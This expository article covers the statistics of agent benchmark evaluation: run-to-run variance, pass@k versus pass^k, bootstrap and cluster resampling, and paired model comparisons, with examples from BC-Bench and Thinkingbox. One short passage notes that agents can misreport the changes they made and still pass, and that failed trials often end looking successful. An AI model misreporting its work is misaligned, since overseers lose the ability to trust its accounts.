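*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a possible exception. In 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The ceiling for that mean and number of tasks is 4.7 points. A language model grades the tasks and writes new grading criteria each time, but grading noise that is independent between tasks can't push the spread above the ceiling, because p(1 − p) already includes it. An excess beyond chance would require something that raises or lowers many tasks' results in the same run. The excess here is small enough to be chance, although the ceiling is generous because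 it assumes that all 95 tasks are equally hard.

### How large an improvement has to be

If two agents run once each on SWE-bench Verified, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points (the median in the experiment), the difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 points, to be significant at the 5% level. A true difference of 4.2 points would reach significance only half the time. The last column of the table gives the true difference that would reach significance 80% of the time.

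| Runs per agent | Observed difference needed | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 36 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points from single runs, but differences that small can't be distinguished from chance here. If one agent is truly 2 points better than another, it will still score lower about 17% of the time when each is run once. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that single runs changed the order of four models 29.3% of the time on a question-answering benchmark, where the two weakest models were 1.5 points apart.

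Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each agent several times and choosing the number of runs in advance. For a true difference Δ and a standard deviation σ between runs, their formula for the number of runs per agent is

2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]².

With σ = 1.5, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The paper also recommends reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside pass@1.

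*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points as a universal constant. The spread depends on the number of tasks and their mix of difficulty. If the mix stays the same, halving the number of tasks raises the standard deviation by about 40%. With the same mix, the standard deviation of 1.5 points would become 3.3 on a benchmark of 101 tasks.

### BC-Bench: working when asked

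Haoran Sun and Klaus Marius Hansen of Microsoft built the 101 tasks in *BC-Bench* from bugs in Business Central, the company's accounting and inventory software for smaller businesses. The agent edits code in a specialised language called AL, and tests check whether it fixed the bug. Sun and Hansen ran every configuration five times on all the tasks. They report the mean score with a 95% interval, and pass^5, which with five trials is the share of tasks solved every time.

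BC-Bench leaves out pass@k because it rewards eventual success after retries, whereas engineers "care more about whether an agent works reliably when asked". The choice of metric affects how the models compare. In GitHub Copilot's harness, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 had mean scores of 60.8% and 59.8%, but their pass^5 scores were 49.5% and 38.6%, though the two models ran on slightly different versions of the benchmark. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks reporting only pass@1 can't measure reliability.

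Pass@5 would still be the fairer measure for a developer who already has a test that reproduces the bug and can use it to pick a working patch.

BC-Bench's tasks mostly don't fit this case. The tests that decide whether a patch is correct come from the engineers who fixed the bug, so someone with only a bug report doesn't have them. Compiling the patches would help little, because only 10 of the 176 failed trials by Claude Opus 4.6 in Copilot failed to build. The agent could write its own test, but BC-Bench measures that skill separately, and the best configuration produced a valid test 60.4% of the time even when given the correct fix. On two tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted the same wrong patch all five times, so even a perfect test could not have identified a correct one. Pass^5 and the mean are therefore better guides for BC-Bench's intended users.

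### An interval from five scores

Sun and Hansen computed the interval by reducing each run to a single score and resampling the five scores 10,000 times. They used the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) method, which moves the two cut-offs of a plain percentile interval to allow for skew and for resamples that are not centred on the observed score. The interval is meant to show how much the mean would vary with new runs on the same 101 tasks.

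Bootstrapping five scores can produce only C(9, 5) = 126 different resamples if order doesn't matter, according to a formula in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014). The 10,000 draws just repeat these.

The bootstrap interval is also too narrow, for two reasons. First, as with a scenario's trials, resampling only a few values makes the standard error too small. With five scores, it is √(4/5) = 0.894 times the usual one, or about 11% too small. Second, five scores give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. The standard t interval allows for this by extending 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean instead of 1.96, but a bootstrap interval has no such allowance. Together, these two effects make a normal-style bootstrap interval about 63% as wide as the t interval (0.894 × 1.96/2.78 ≈ 0.63).

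For example, suppose five runs score 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%. The mean is 64%. Its usual standard error is 1.41 points, and its bootstrap standard error is 1.26 points.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap percentiles | 61.6–66.4% |
| 1.96 bootstrap standard errors each side | 61.5–66.5% |
| t interval | 60.1–67.9% |

BCa corrects for skew, and the scores here are symmetric, so it gives practically the same result as the plain percentiles. Hesterberg points out that it doesn't adjust for intervals being too narrow.

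Hesterberg calculates that an interval this narrow misses the true mean 7.7% of the time on each side, so its coverage is about 85% instead of 95%. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) simulated percentile intervals for the mean of five normally distributed values. Coverage was 81.0% with 50 resamples, 83.1% with 100 and 83.8% with 5,000.

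More resamples can't close the gap, because no resampled mean can lie outside the range of the five scores. All five scores fall on the same side of the true mean with probability 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%, and the interval then always misses it. Wang and colleagues conclude that coverage can't exceed 93.75% with five values. Their simulation assumes normal data, which is reasonable for scores that average over many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested their twelve sets of run scores for normality and found a clear departure in only one, though the test is weak with only ten runs.

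Some of the intervals in the BC-Bench paper may not come from a bootstrap. Seven of the nine for bug fixing are exactly symmetric around the mean, which is unusual for a bootstrap of five scores. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in version 0.2.0 is 58.3% to 61.3%, but neither limit is a possible average of five scores out of 101, which must be a whole number of 505ths. The nearest possible values are 58.2% and 58.4% for the lower limit and 61.2% and 61.4% for the upper. Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard gives the same result an interval of 58.2% to 61.2%, which a bootstrap could produce. Both intervals are equally wide, so both are probably too narrow. For GPT-5.2-Codex, correcting for the factor of 0.63 would widen the leaderboard interval from 59.2%–62.0% to roughly 58.6%–63.0%.

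### Using the trials behind the five scores

The simplest correction is to report the t interval, which needs only the five scores. But the standard deviation of five scores is typically off by about a third, so the interval's width varies a lot between experiments.

The five runs also contain 505 separate results, and estimating p(1 − p) for each task uses all of them. This formula serves the same purpose as the cybersecurity study's resampling of trials within each task. Claude Opus 4.6 in Copilot failed 176 times across 50 tasks. The estimated standard deviation of a single run is between 2.0 and 3.5 points, no matter how those failures are divided among the 50 tasks. The published interval of 62.6% to 67.6% implies a standard deviation of about 3 points, so independent trials can account for the spread in BC-Bench as well.

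The five run scores would reflect a disturbance that affected a whole run, but the task-level calculation, like resampling within tasks, would largely miss it. An evaluator with both can compare them, although with five runs only a large discrepancy would be noticeable.

Sun and Hansen compare models task by task instead of relying on the five-score intervals. For each task, they subtract one configuration's number of successful trials from the other's. They then calculate how often the total difference would be at least as large if the sign of each task's difference were random. In Copilot, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 5.3 points (p = 0.026). With Opus 4.6, Claude Code beat Copilot by 3.4 points (p = 0.075), so Sun and Hansen do not count the difference between the two harnesses as significant.

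## Thinkingbox: one model comparison judged by three metrics

Sun and Hansen reported the mean and pass^5 for BC-Bench, but not pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, reported all three metrics for two agents on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows. One agent was the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, and the other was a version of it that Microsoft had trained further.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox. Its 507 scenarios are support requests in five domains: online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and at a consulting firm. The agent has to follow company policy, ask a simulated user for missing details and change the right records. In one failed trial, a newly promoted bank employee wanted more access to an admin panel. The agent checked the employee's role and tried to grant the access,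 but the tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access. The agent never recovered from the error.

A program compares the final database with the correct one. The trial fails if a change is missing, a value is wrong or there is an extra change. In 30 scenarios, a language model also checks the agent's last message. In the other 477, an agent that makes the right changes but misreports them still passes. Checking the database matters because failed trials often look successful. In 81% of about 80,000 failed trials by 12 models, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally.

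Li and colleagues ran 20 trials of every scenario, or 10,140 per model. The table shows four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Mean | Solved at least once (pass@20) | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 89.3 | 7.5 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same mean, but Kimi K3 has 116 more scenarios that it solved at least once and 163 fewer that it solved in every trial.

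### Qwen before and after training

Microsoft trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on 187 scenarios outside the benchmark. The model attempted each scenario eight times, and training made the behaviour in the successful trials more likely. Li and colleagues chose training scenarios on which the original model appeared to have a success probability between 0.08 and 0.90.

Milletarì and Kundu report these mean pass rates, with the standard error of each gain in brackets:

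| Domain | Original | Trained | Gain | Scenarios up / down / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | 0.534 | 0.627 | 0.093 (0.011) | 62 / 24 / 18 |
| Car insurance | 0.479 | 0.565 | 0.086 (0.011) | 58 / 28 / 14 |
| Consulting support | 0.457 | 0.545 | 0.088 (0.011) | 57 / 30 / 14 |
| Retail | 0.640 | 0.679 | 0.039 (0.008) | 45 / 16 / 37 |
| Banking support | 0.479 | 0.624 | 0.145 (0.012) | 69 / 28 / 7 |

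After training, the mean rose in every domain, and from 51.7% to 60.8% overall. But for pass@5 and pass@20, the 95% intervals for the difference between the models included zero, and at k = 20 the two were almost indistinguishable. Pass^5 and pass^20 were higher after training, though Milletarì and Kundu only plot these scores and don't test the differences. They conclude that training mainly made the agent more consistent on scenarios it could already solve.

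The three metrics can disagree because they give different weight to the same gain. Here are three scenarios whose success probability p rises by 0.2:

| Change in p | Gain in mean | Gain in pass@5 | Gain in pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.672 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.672 |

Pass@5 rises mostly when the agent improves on scenarios it rarely solves, and pass^5 rises mostly when it improves on those it nearly always solves. If a scenario's p falls from 0.1 to 0, its pass@5 drops by 0.41, about as much as 13 scenarios gain in total when they rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The observed pass rate fell on 126 of the 507 scenarios, so a few losses among the hardest could have cancelled many gains elsewhere in pass@5.

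### Did training make new scenarios solvable?

This kind of training works by contrasting successes with failures. If all eight trials at a scenario fail, as happens 92% of the time when p = 0.01, there is no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most in need of a new approach therefore provide no signal. Microsoft's selection had already left out most such scenarios.

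Training can also make rare solutions rarer, because it shifts probability toward the approaches that already work most often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

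The Thinkingbox results fit this account but can't settle the question. The original Qwen failed all 20 trials on 54 scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu count 35 scenarios that neither version solved, so the trained model solved 19 of the 54 at least once, assuming both papers used the same trials (their mean scores match in every domain). Since pass@20 hardly changed, the original must have solved about as many scenarios that the trained model never did.

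Some of this turnover is probably chance. A scenario with a success probability of p = 0.05 fails all 20 trials 36% of the time, so it can look solvable for one model and unsolvable for the other even if both are equally likely to solve it. The turnover also limits what the comparison could detect. With 19 scenarios moving each way, the difference in pass@20 has a standard error of √38/507, or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is about ±12 scenarios, so training could have made ten more scenarios solvable without producing a significant difference.

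The word "solvable" is also a problem. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, call a problem solvable if the agent would succeed at least once given unlimited attempts, so no finite number of failures can show that a problem is unsolvable. Nearly every problem may also count as solvable under this definition, since, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would eventually include a correct solution. In practice, solvability has to be defined for a fixed number of trials, such as 20.

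With a limited number of trials, an agent can start solving new scenarios without learning any new step. Suppose a scenario takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right half the time. It completes a trial with probability 0.5^10, about 0.001, and its pass@20 is 2%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 0.8, a trial succeeds with probability 0.107 and pass@20 is 90%. The distinction between doing familiar steps more reliably and solving new problems is therefore much less sharp for agents than for a model that answers a question in one step.

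Zhu and colleagues, whose trained agents stayed ahead as k grew, found something similar. Given the same situation, the trained model chose the better next action less than half the time on the two tasks they tested. Its advantage came from recovering after mistakes. When both models continued from the same error in a navigation game, the trained one succeeded 51.3% of the time and the original 38.6%.

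Zhai and colleagues tested directly for new solutions by running 64 trials on each problem. After they trained a small Qwen model to use a search tool, it solved 10 search questions that the original never solved, but never solved 2 that the original had. On mathematics problems without the tool, which the training did not cover, it gained 3 and lost 3. They conclude that training "genuinely enlarges" what the agent can do. That may be right, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would still occur about 4% of the time.

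### Splitting the variance of the mean

To derive the earlier formula for the variance of a mean pass rate, let v be the variance of p across the population of scenarios, and let w be the average of p(1 − p).

One scenario's observed rate c/n can differ from the population mean for two reasons. The scenario may be easier or harder than average, which contributes a variance of v. Its n trials may also be lucky or unlucky, which contributes p(1 − p)/n, or w/n on average. The luck averages out to zero whatever p is, so it is uncorrelated with difficulty and the two variances add up. Averaging over M independent scenarios divides the sum by M:

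variance of the mean = (v + w/n) / M.

For the original Qwen on banking support, the published mean and standard error imply that v is about 0.09 and w about 0.16. The formula then gives these standard errors:

| Trials per scenario | 104 scenarios | 208 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Unlimited | 0.029 | 0.021 |

Running more trials per scenario reduces only w/n, so going from one trial to five helps a lot, while going from 20 to a million would hardly help. One trial at each of 208 scenarios is about as precise as five trials at each of 104, and uses 40% as many trials.

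The best balance depends on what a new scenario costs. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of trials that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget:

n = √[(w/v) × (cost of a new scenario / cost of a trial)].

If writing and checking a scenario costs as much as 100 trials, the banking figures give about 13 trials per scenario. The 99 programming problems, where w/v was only 0.28, would give about 5.

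The ratio is low because, on an average of 80% of problems, the models in that study either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, compared with about 40% for Qwen on banking support. Qwen had the same result every time on just 18% of the Thinkingbox scenarios, although a mixed result is also more likely in 20 trials than in five.

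### Counting every trial as a new scenario

Pooling all nM trials as if each came from a different scenario gives a variance of (v + w)/(nM), which wrongly divides v by n as well. Trials of the same scenario share its p, so a success in one makes a success in the others more likely. Pooling ignores this and makes the variance too small by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × v/(v + w).

In the simulation by Milletarì and Kundu described earlier, with 20 trials of each of 20 scenarios, pooling gave a standard error of 0.025 when the correct value was 0.073. Chance variation between trials of the same scenario would by itself produce a standard error of only 0.020. Running unlimited trials of the same 20 scenarios would remove that variation but lower the correct standard error only to 0.071. The pooled standard error would keep shrinking as trials were added, to about 0.011 with 100 per scenario.

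In the study by Zhou and colleagues, pooling made intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their 16-model leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

### The standard error of a gain

Qwen gained 0.145 on banking support, with a reported standard error of 0.012. The two scores themselves have much larger standard errors, 0.030 and 0.034. The standard error of the gain matches what chance variation between trials would produce on its own, √[(0.16 + 0.12)/(20 × 104)], where 0.12 is w for the trained model. It therefore measures uncertainty about the gain on these 104 scenarios, not on banking requests in general.

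For new requests the standard error must be larger, since training helped on some scenarios and hurt on others. If the two scores were independent, it would be √(0.030² + 0.034²), or 0.045. But both models faced the same scenarios, and a hard one tends to lower both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels in the difference. The standard error probably lies between 0.012 and 0.045, and the banking gain is over three times the larger figure. For retail, the same reasoning gives a standard error between 0.008 and 0.059. The retail gain is only 0.039, so its size on new requests is quite uncertain. Over all 507 scenarios, the gain of 9.1 points is about four standard errors, even if the two scores are treated as independent.

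This analysis treats the scenarios as random draws from some population. Li and colleagues state that they do not claim their scenarios are a representative sample of office work.

Because of this cancellation, repeated trials can be very useful for comparing two similar models even when they do little to reduce the error of a single score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models question by question and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the error of the difference than the choice of questions did. For two typical models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant if each model answers once and the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

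### Two estimates of pass^k

Li and colleagues estimate pass^k with the plug-in formula (c/n)^k, which the practical guide *Pass@k vs Pass^k* also gives. For ten successes in 20 trials and k = 5, the plug-in estimate is 0.5^5 = 0.031, while the unbiased formula, C(c, k) / C(n, k), gives 252/15,504 = 0.016. The plug-in estimate is higher because it treats the k trials as drawn with replacement. For an agent with a true success rate of 0.5, pass^5 is 0.031, but the plug-in estimate from 20 trials averages 0.048.

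Li and colleagues know their estimate is biased. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a scenario has fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart on difficult scenarios. This is a drawback, but those zeros keep the estimate unbiased by balancing the outcomes where it is too high. Choosing a smaller k or comparing means would separate weak models without adding bias.

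The plug-in formula's bias is largest when k equals n. The unbiased pass^20 from 20 trials is the share of scenarios solved in every trial, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this share as its direct measure of reliability. The plug-in formula also gives 0.36 of a point to a scenario solved in 19 of the 20 trials. For a scenario with p = 0.9, the true pass^20 is 0.12, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.26.

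For the original Qwen, this raises pass^20 from 7.5% to 10.9%. It can also change a ranking. Kimi K3 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 17.6% to 15.5% on the plug-in estimate, but it solved 68 scenarios every time and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70. The published figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, is 241/507, the share of scenarios it solved every time. The plug-in estimate would be higher because another 160 scenarios had mixed results, so this row of the table seems to use the unbiased formula.

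An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials and has an unbiased pass^8 estimate of 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 16.8%. One more success would have raised the unbiased estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%.

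## A simulation of five bootstrap methods: what to resample

The variance formula used for Thinkingbox applies to a mean pass rate. An evaluator who instead bootstraps repeated trials has to decide whether to resample scenarios, trials or both. In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed published a simulation comparing five bootstrap methods that differ in this choice.

The simulated model sorts inputs into four categories. Each input is a scenario, and each label the model gives it is a trial. The engineers set the probability of every right and wrong label, which gave a true accuracy of 0.70. They then simulated 2,000 experiments, each with newly drawn inputs and labels, and computed a 95% interval for each from 5,000 resamples. Since they knew the true accuracy, they could count how many intervals contained it.

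Their target was the accuracy of a single trial on the whole population of inputs. For a fixed benchmark, an evaluator would redraw only the trials, as in the cybersecurity study. The five methods are:

- Single trial: record one trial of each scenario and resample the results.
- Single draw: record several trials of each scenario, resample the scenarios, and pick one random trial each time a scenario comes up.
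- Cluster bootstrap: resample whole scenarios and keep all the trials of each.
- Two-level bootstrap: resample scenarios, then resample the trials within each scenario drawn.
- Majority label: replace each scenario's labels with the most common one, breaking ties at random, and resample the results.

With 200 scenarios, the results were:

| Method | Trials per scenario | Coverage | Average width |
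|---|---|---|---|
| Single trial | 1 | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Single draw | 5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 5 | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Two-level bootstrap | 5 | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Majority label | 5 | 0.0% | 0.089 |

A coverage figure near 95% has a standard error of about 0.5 points here, so the single-trial and cluster methods both have roughly the right coverage. The cluster interval is less than half as wide because it uses five times as many trials.

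The cluster bootstrap accounts for chance in the trials without redrawing them, because that chance is already part of the spread between the scenarios' recorded scores, as in the Thinkingbox formula.

The single-draw interval is too wide because the reported accuracy averages five trials per scenario, while each resample contains only one. The interval is as wide as it would be for an experiment with one trial per scenario, however many trials the evaluator records. A deployed system may well give only one answer per input, but that doesn't make the estimate of its average accuracy less precise.

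The majority-label interval fails because a majority vote has a different accuracy from a single trial. With two labels and a 0.7 chance that each trial is right, the majority of three trials would be right with probability 0.7^3 + 3 × 0.7^2 × 0.3 = 0.784. In the four-label simulation, the most common of five labels is right about 88% of the time, so a typical interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.92 and misses 0.70. The interval would be reasonable for a system that takes the vote.

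### Counting trial noise twice

The excess width of the two-level interval can be calculated. As before, v is the variance of p across scenarios and w is the average of p(1 − p). With n trials of each of M scenarios, the true variance of the mean is (v + w/n)/M, and redrawing whole scenarios already reproduces it. Redrawing the trials as well adds trial noise a second time, reduced slightly because resampling n values understates their variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n. The two-level variance is therefore

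[v + w/n + (n − 1)/n × w/n] / M.

In the simulation, v is 0.0053 and w is 0.2047. For five trials, the terms in brackets add up to 0.0790, compared with 0.0462 for the true variance. The square root of their ratio is 1.31, so the two-level interval should be 31% too wide.

| Trials per scenario | Predicted width ratio | Observed width ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

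*Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* describes the same double counting in medical data, where patients belong to clusters such as clinics. It corrects this by shrinking the cluster means toward the overall mean before adding resampled individual deviations. This works for averages, but the synthetic results are no longer zeros and ones, so there is no success count to put into the pass@k formula.

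Asparouhov and Muthén (2025), in *Bootstrap in Two-level models*, simulated 100 clusters of 20 observations. Two-level resampling overstated the standard errors of quantities that vary within clusters by 28–37%, while cluster resampling was off by at most 8%. The two methods gave nearly the same standard error for the overall mean, because most of its variance came from differences between clusters.

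Theory also supports the cluster bootstrap. Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, proved that under both models they studied, its variance estimates are consistent, meaning they approach the true variance as the data grow. According to Indeed, they also found "excess variation" in two-level resampling. They found that the cluster bootstrap underestimated the variance too, but with far fewer clusters than the 100 to 400 that Indeed simulated.

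### How the comparison changes for agents

The cost of double counting depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of a single result's variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

ICC = v / (v + w).

The ICC is 0 when every scenario has the same p, and 1 when all trials of a scenario always give the same result.

Indeed's simulated model has an ICC of only 0.025, which exaggerates the differences between the methods. Agents' ICCs are usually higher. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, reports 0.48 from a pilot. With five trials per scenario, two-level intervals would be about 12% too wide at an ICC of 0.304, 7% at 0.48 and less than 3% at 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues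 measured on programming problems.

Zhou and colleagues resampled problems and then runs, and their intervals show this small excess. The intervals were 2.05 times as wide as pooled ones, while the ratio predicted from the ICC is 1.99 without double counting and 2.04 with it.

A high ICC probably also explains why two-level resampling does well elsewhere. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated agents that operate graphical interfaces, with success probabilities mostly near 0 or 1. Redrawing only trials gave 17% coverage. Redrawing environment configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and adding scenarios raised it to 95%. Because the last method still redrew configurations and trials, this comparison doesn't test redrawing whole scenarios alone.

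In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found that, for classifiers of texts grouped by writer, the two-level method was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap if each writer had a moderate number of texts. It was too conservative if each had only a few. The method's extra variance may have offset factors that make intervals too narrow, such as small samples and scores close to 1. Indeed's simulation largely avoided both problems because it used at least 100 scenarios and an accuracy of 0.70.

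Agent studies often have fewer scenarios. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and used the cluster bootstrap. Its intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated the 75 attempts as independent, but they are probably still about 12% too narrow, for the same reasons as BC-Bench's intervals from five run scores.

### Miller's case for a formula

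Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers bootstrapping "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". For the mean of many independent scenarios, the central limit theorem gives an approximately normal distribution, whose standard error is

standard deviation of the M scenario scores / √M.

When an evaluator runs several trials of each scenario, the scenario's score is the average of its trials. This formula, like the cluster bootstrap, treats the scenario as the unit. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent.

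Indeed's engineers tried the formula on their simulated data. With 200 scenarios and five trials, its intervals contained the true accuracy 94.7% of the time and had an average width of 0.0594, compared with 95.2% and 0.0592 for the cluster bootstrap. The engineers accept that either method works for accuracy, but they prefer the bootstrap because it needs no new derivation when the score is nonlinear and can adjust for skew when the score is something like average cost.

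They tested this on Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. With 200 scenarios and five trials, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true kappa 94.3% of the time, and the BCa correction raised this to 94.8%. They knew of no simple formula for kappa with repeated trials.

The bootstrap is less necessary for pass@k than this argument suggests. Pass@k is nonlinear in each scenario's p, but the benchmark score is still an ordinary average of M scenario scores, so Miller's formula applies. It also applies to F1 if the evaluator computes F1 for each scenario and then averages. Miller criticises the Llama 3 technical report for using the pass-or-fail formula √(m(1 − m)/M), where m is the mean score, even for fractional scores such as F1. This tends to make the interval too wide, because fractional scores vary less than zeros and ones with the same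 mean.

### Pass@k and F1 by scenario

To apply the cluster bootstrap to pass@k, the evaluator computes the unbiased estimate for each scenario once and then resamples the scenario scores. For example, if an agent makes five trials at each of five scenarios and k is 3, the evaluator computes five pass@3 estimates, one per scenario, and draws five of them with replacement for each bootstrap sample.

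| Scenario | Successes | Estimate of pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.62. A resample of scenarios 2, 2, 5, 1 and 3 gives 0.68, and thousands of such resamples give a standard error of 0.156. Miller's formula gives 0.174. The gap comes from having only five scenarios and would be about 0.25% with 200 scenarios.

The resampled scores centre on the reported 0.62 because each scenario keeps the same score each time it is drawn. If the evaluator also resampled the trials, the centre would drop to 0.55, because drawing the same trial more than once biases pass@3 downward. Two-level resampling can therefore centre a pass@k interval on the wrong value as well as make it too wide.

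For pass@k F1, the scenario score is the weighted average of sorted F1 scores described in the ITBench section. Everything else stays the same. The evaluator needs only n ≥ k trials per scenario, because the variance is estimated from the spread between scenarios. Estimating the trial noise separately with the exact formula would take 2k trials per scenario.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) used this procedure for pass^k on 97 tasks with four trials each. It also reports a "hold rate", the share of successful trials whose next trial also succeeded. The hold rate depends on the order of the trials, so each task's full record has to be kept intact rather than its trials redrawn. Some resamples may contain no successful trial followed by another trial, which leaves the hold rate undefined. The paper's plan was to exclude those resamples and report how many there were.

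Sometimes even a whole scenario is too small a unit to resample. If a benchmark has ten variations of one outage, they may all be easy or all be hard, and the evaluator should resample them as a group. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

### F1 pooled over scenarios

Another way to compute F1 is to add up the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and missed items (FN) across all scenarios first:

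pooled F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose one scenario has a single fault, which the agent finds without any false alarms. Another has nine faults, of which the agent finds three while also reporting three healthy components. The F1 scores are 1 and 0.4, which average 0.7. Pooling the counts gives 4 true positives, 3 false positives and 6 missed faults, for an F1 of 0.47. Averaging weights the two scenarios equally, while pooling gives more weight to the one with more faults.

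Pooled F1 is a ratio of totals, so Miller's formula for a mean doesn't apply directly. In the cluster bootstrap, the evaluator draws whole scenarios, keeping each one's three counts together, then adds up the counts and computes F1 from the totals. Averaging the scenarios' F1 scores inside each resample would give an interval for a different metric.

An evaluator can include repeated trials by adding up their counts. For pass@k, the evaluator also has to define the best trial. One option is to select it by F1 within each scenario, average its three counts using the best-of-k weights, and then pool those averages. The weights account for every group of k trials, and resampling whole scenarios doesn't change them.

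*CTBench* (Yan, Dai et al., 2026) tests agents that troubleshoot telephone networks. It reports accuracy, averaged over tasks, and an evidence score, which is the share of necessary diagnostic commands that the agent ran. The evidence score is pooled across tasks, and its standard error comes from 10,000 resamples. On 126 root-cause tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex had an accuracy of 47.6%, with a standard error of 4.5 points, and an evidence score of 51.6%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The paper describes these standard errors as variation across tasks rather than runs, but with only one trial per task, the differences between tasks also include chance variation in each trial.

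Anglin found that bootstrap percentile intervals for F1 could contain the true value far less than 95% of the time in small samples or when performance was high. If an agent made no mistakes in any recorded scenario, every resample would have an F1 of 1 and the interval would have zero width.

### Comparing two agents

When two agents face the same scenarios, the evaluator should draw the same scenarios for both in each resample and record the difference between their scores. Suppose a second agent succeeds 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0 times on the five scenarios in the table above. Its pass@3 estimates are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which average 0.70. In the resample with scenarios 2, 2, 5, 1 and 3, it scores 0.78 and the first agent scores 0.68, a difference of 0.10.

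Applying Miller's formula to the five differences gives a standard error of 0.058 for the average difference of 0.08. Treating the two scores as independent would give 0.258, because it leaves out the covariance in the formula for the variance of the difference:

variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × their covariance.

Two agents' separate intervals can overlap even when the paired interval for their difference excludes zero, so overlap alone doesn't show that the agents are equally good.

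You can check such a comparison by running it on two copies of the same agent. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) did this on customer-service tasks, with runs three days apart. The success rate didn't change, and the paired 95% interval for the difference ran from −6.98 to +7.27 percentage points. An improvement of a few points would be hard to detect in that setup.

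Indeed's engineers used paired resampling to test whether asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers to exam questions. On 1,351 mathematics questions with five trials each, reasoning raised Gemma 3 12B's score by 42.3 points (interval 39.3 to 45.1) and lowered Qwen 3 8B's by 1.0 point (interval −1.6 to −0.4).

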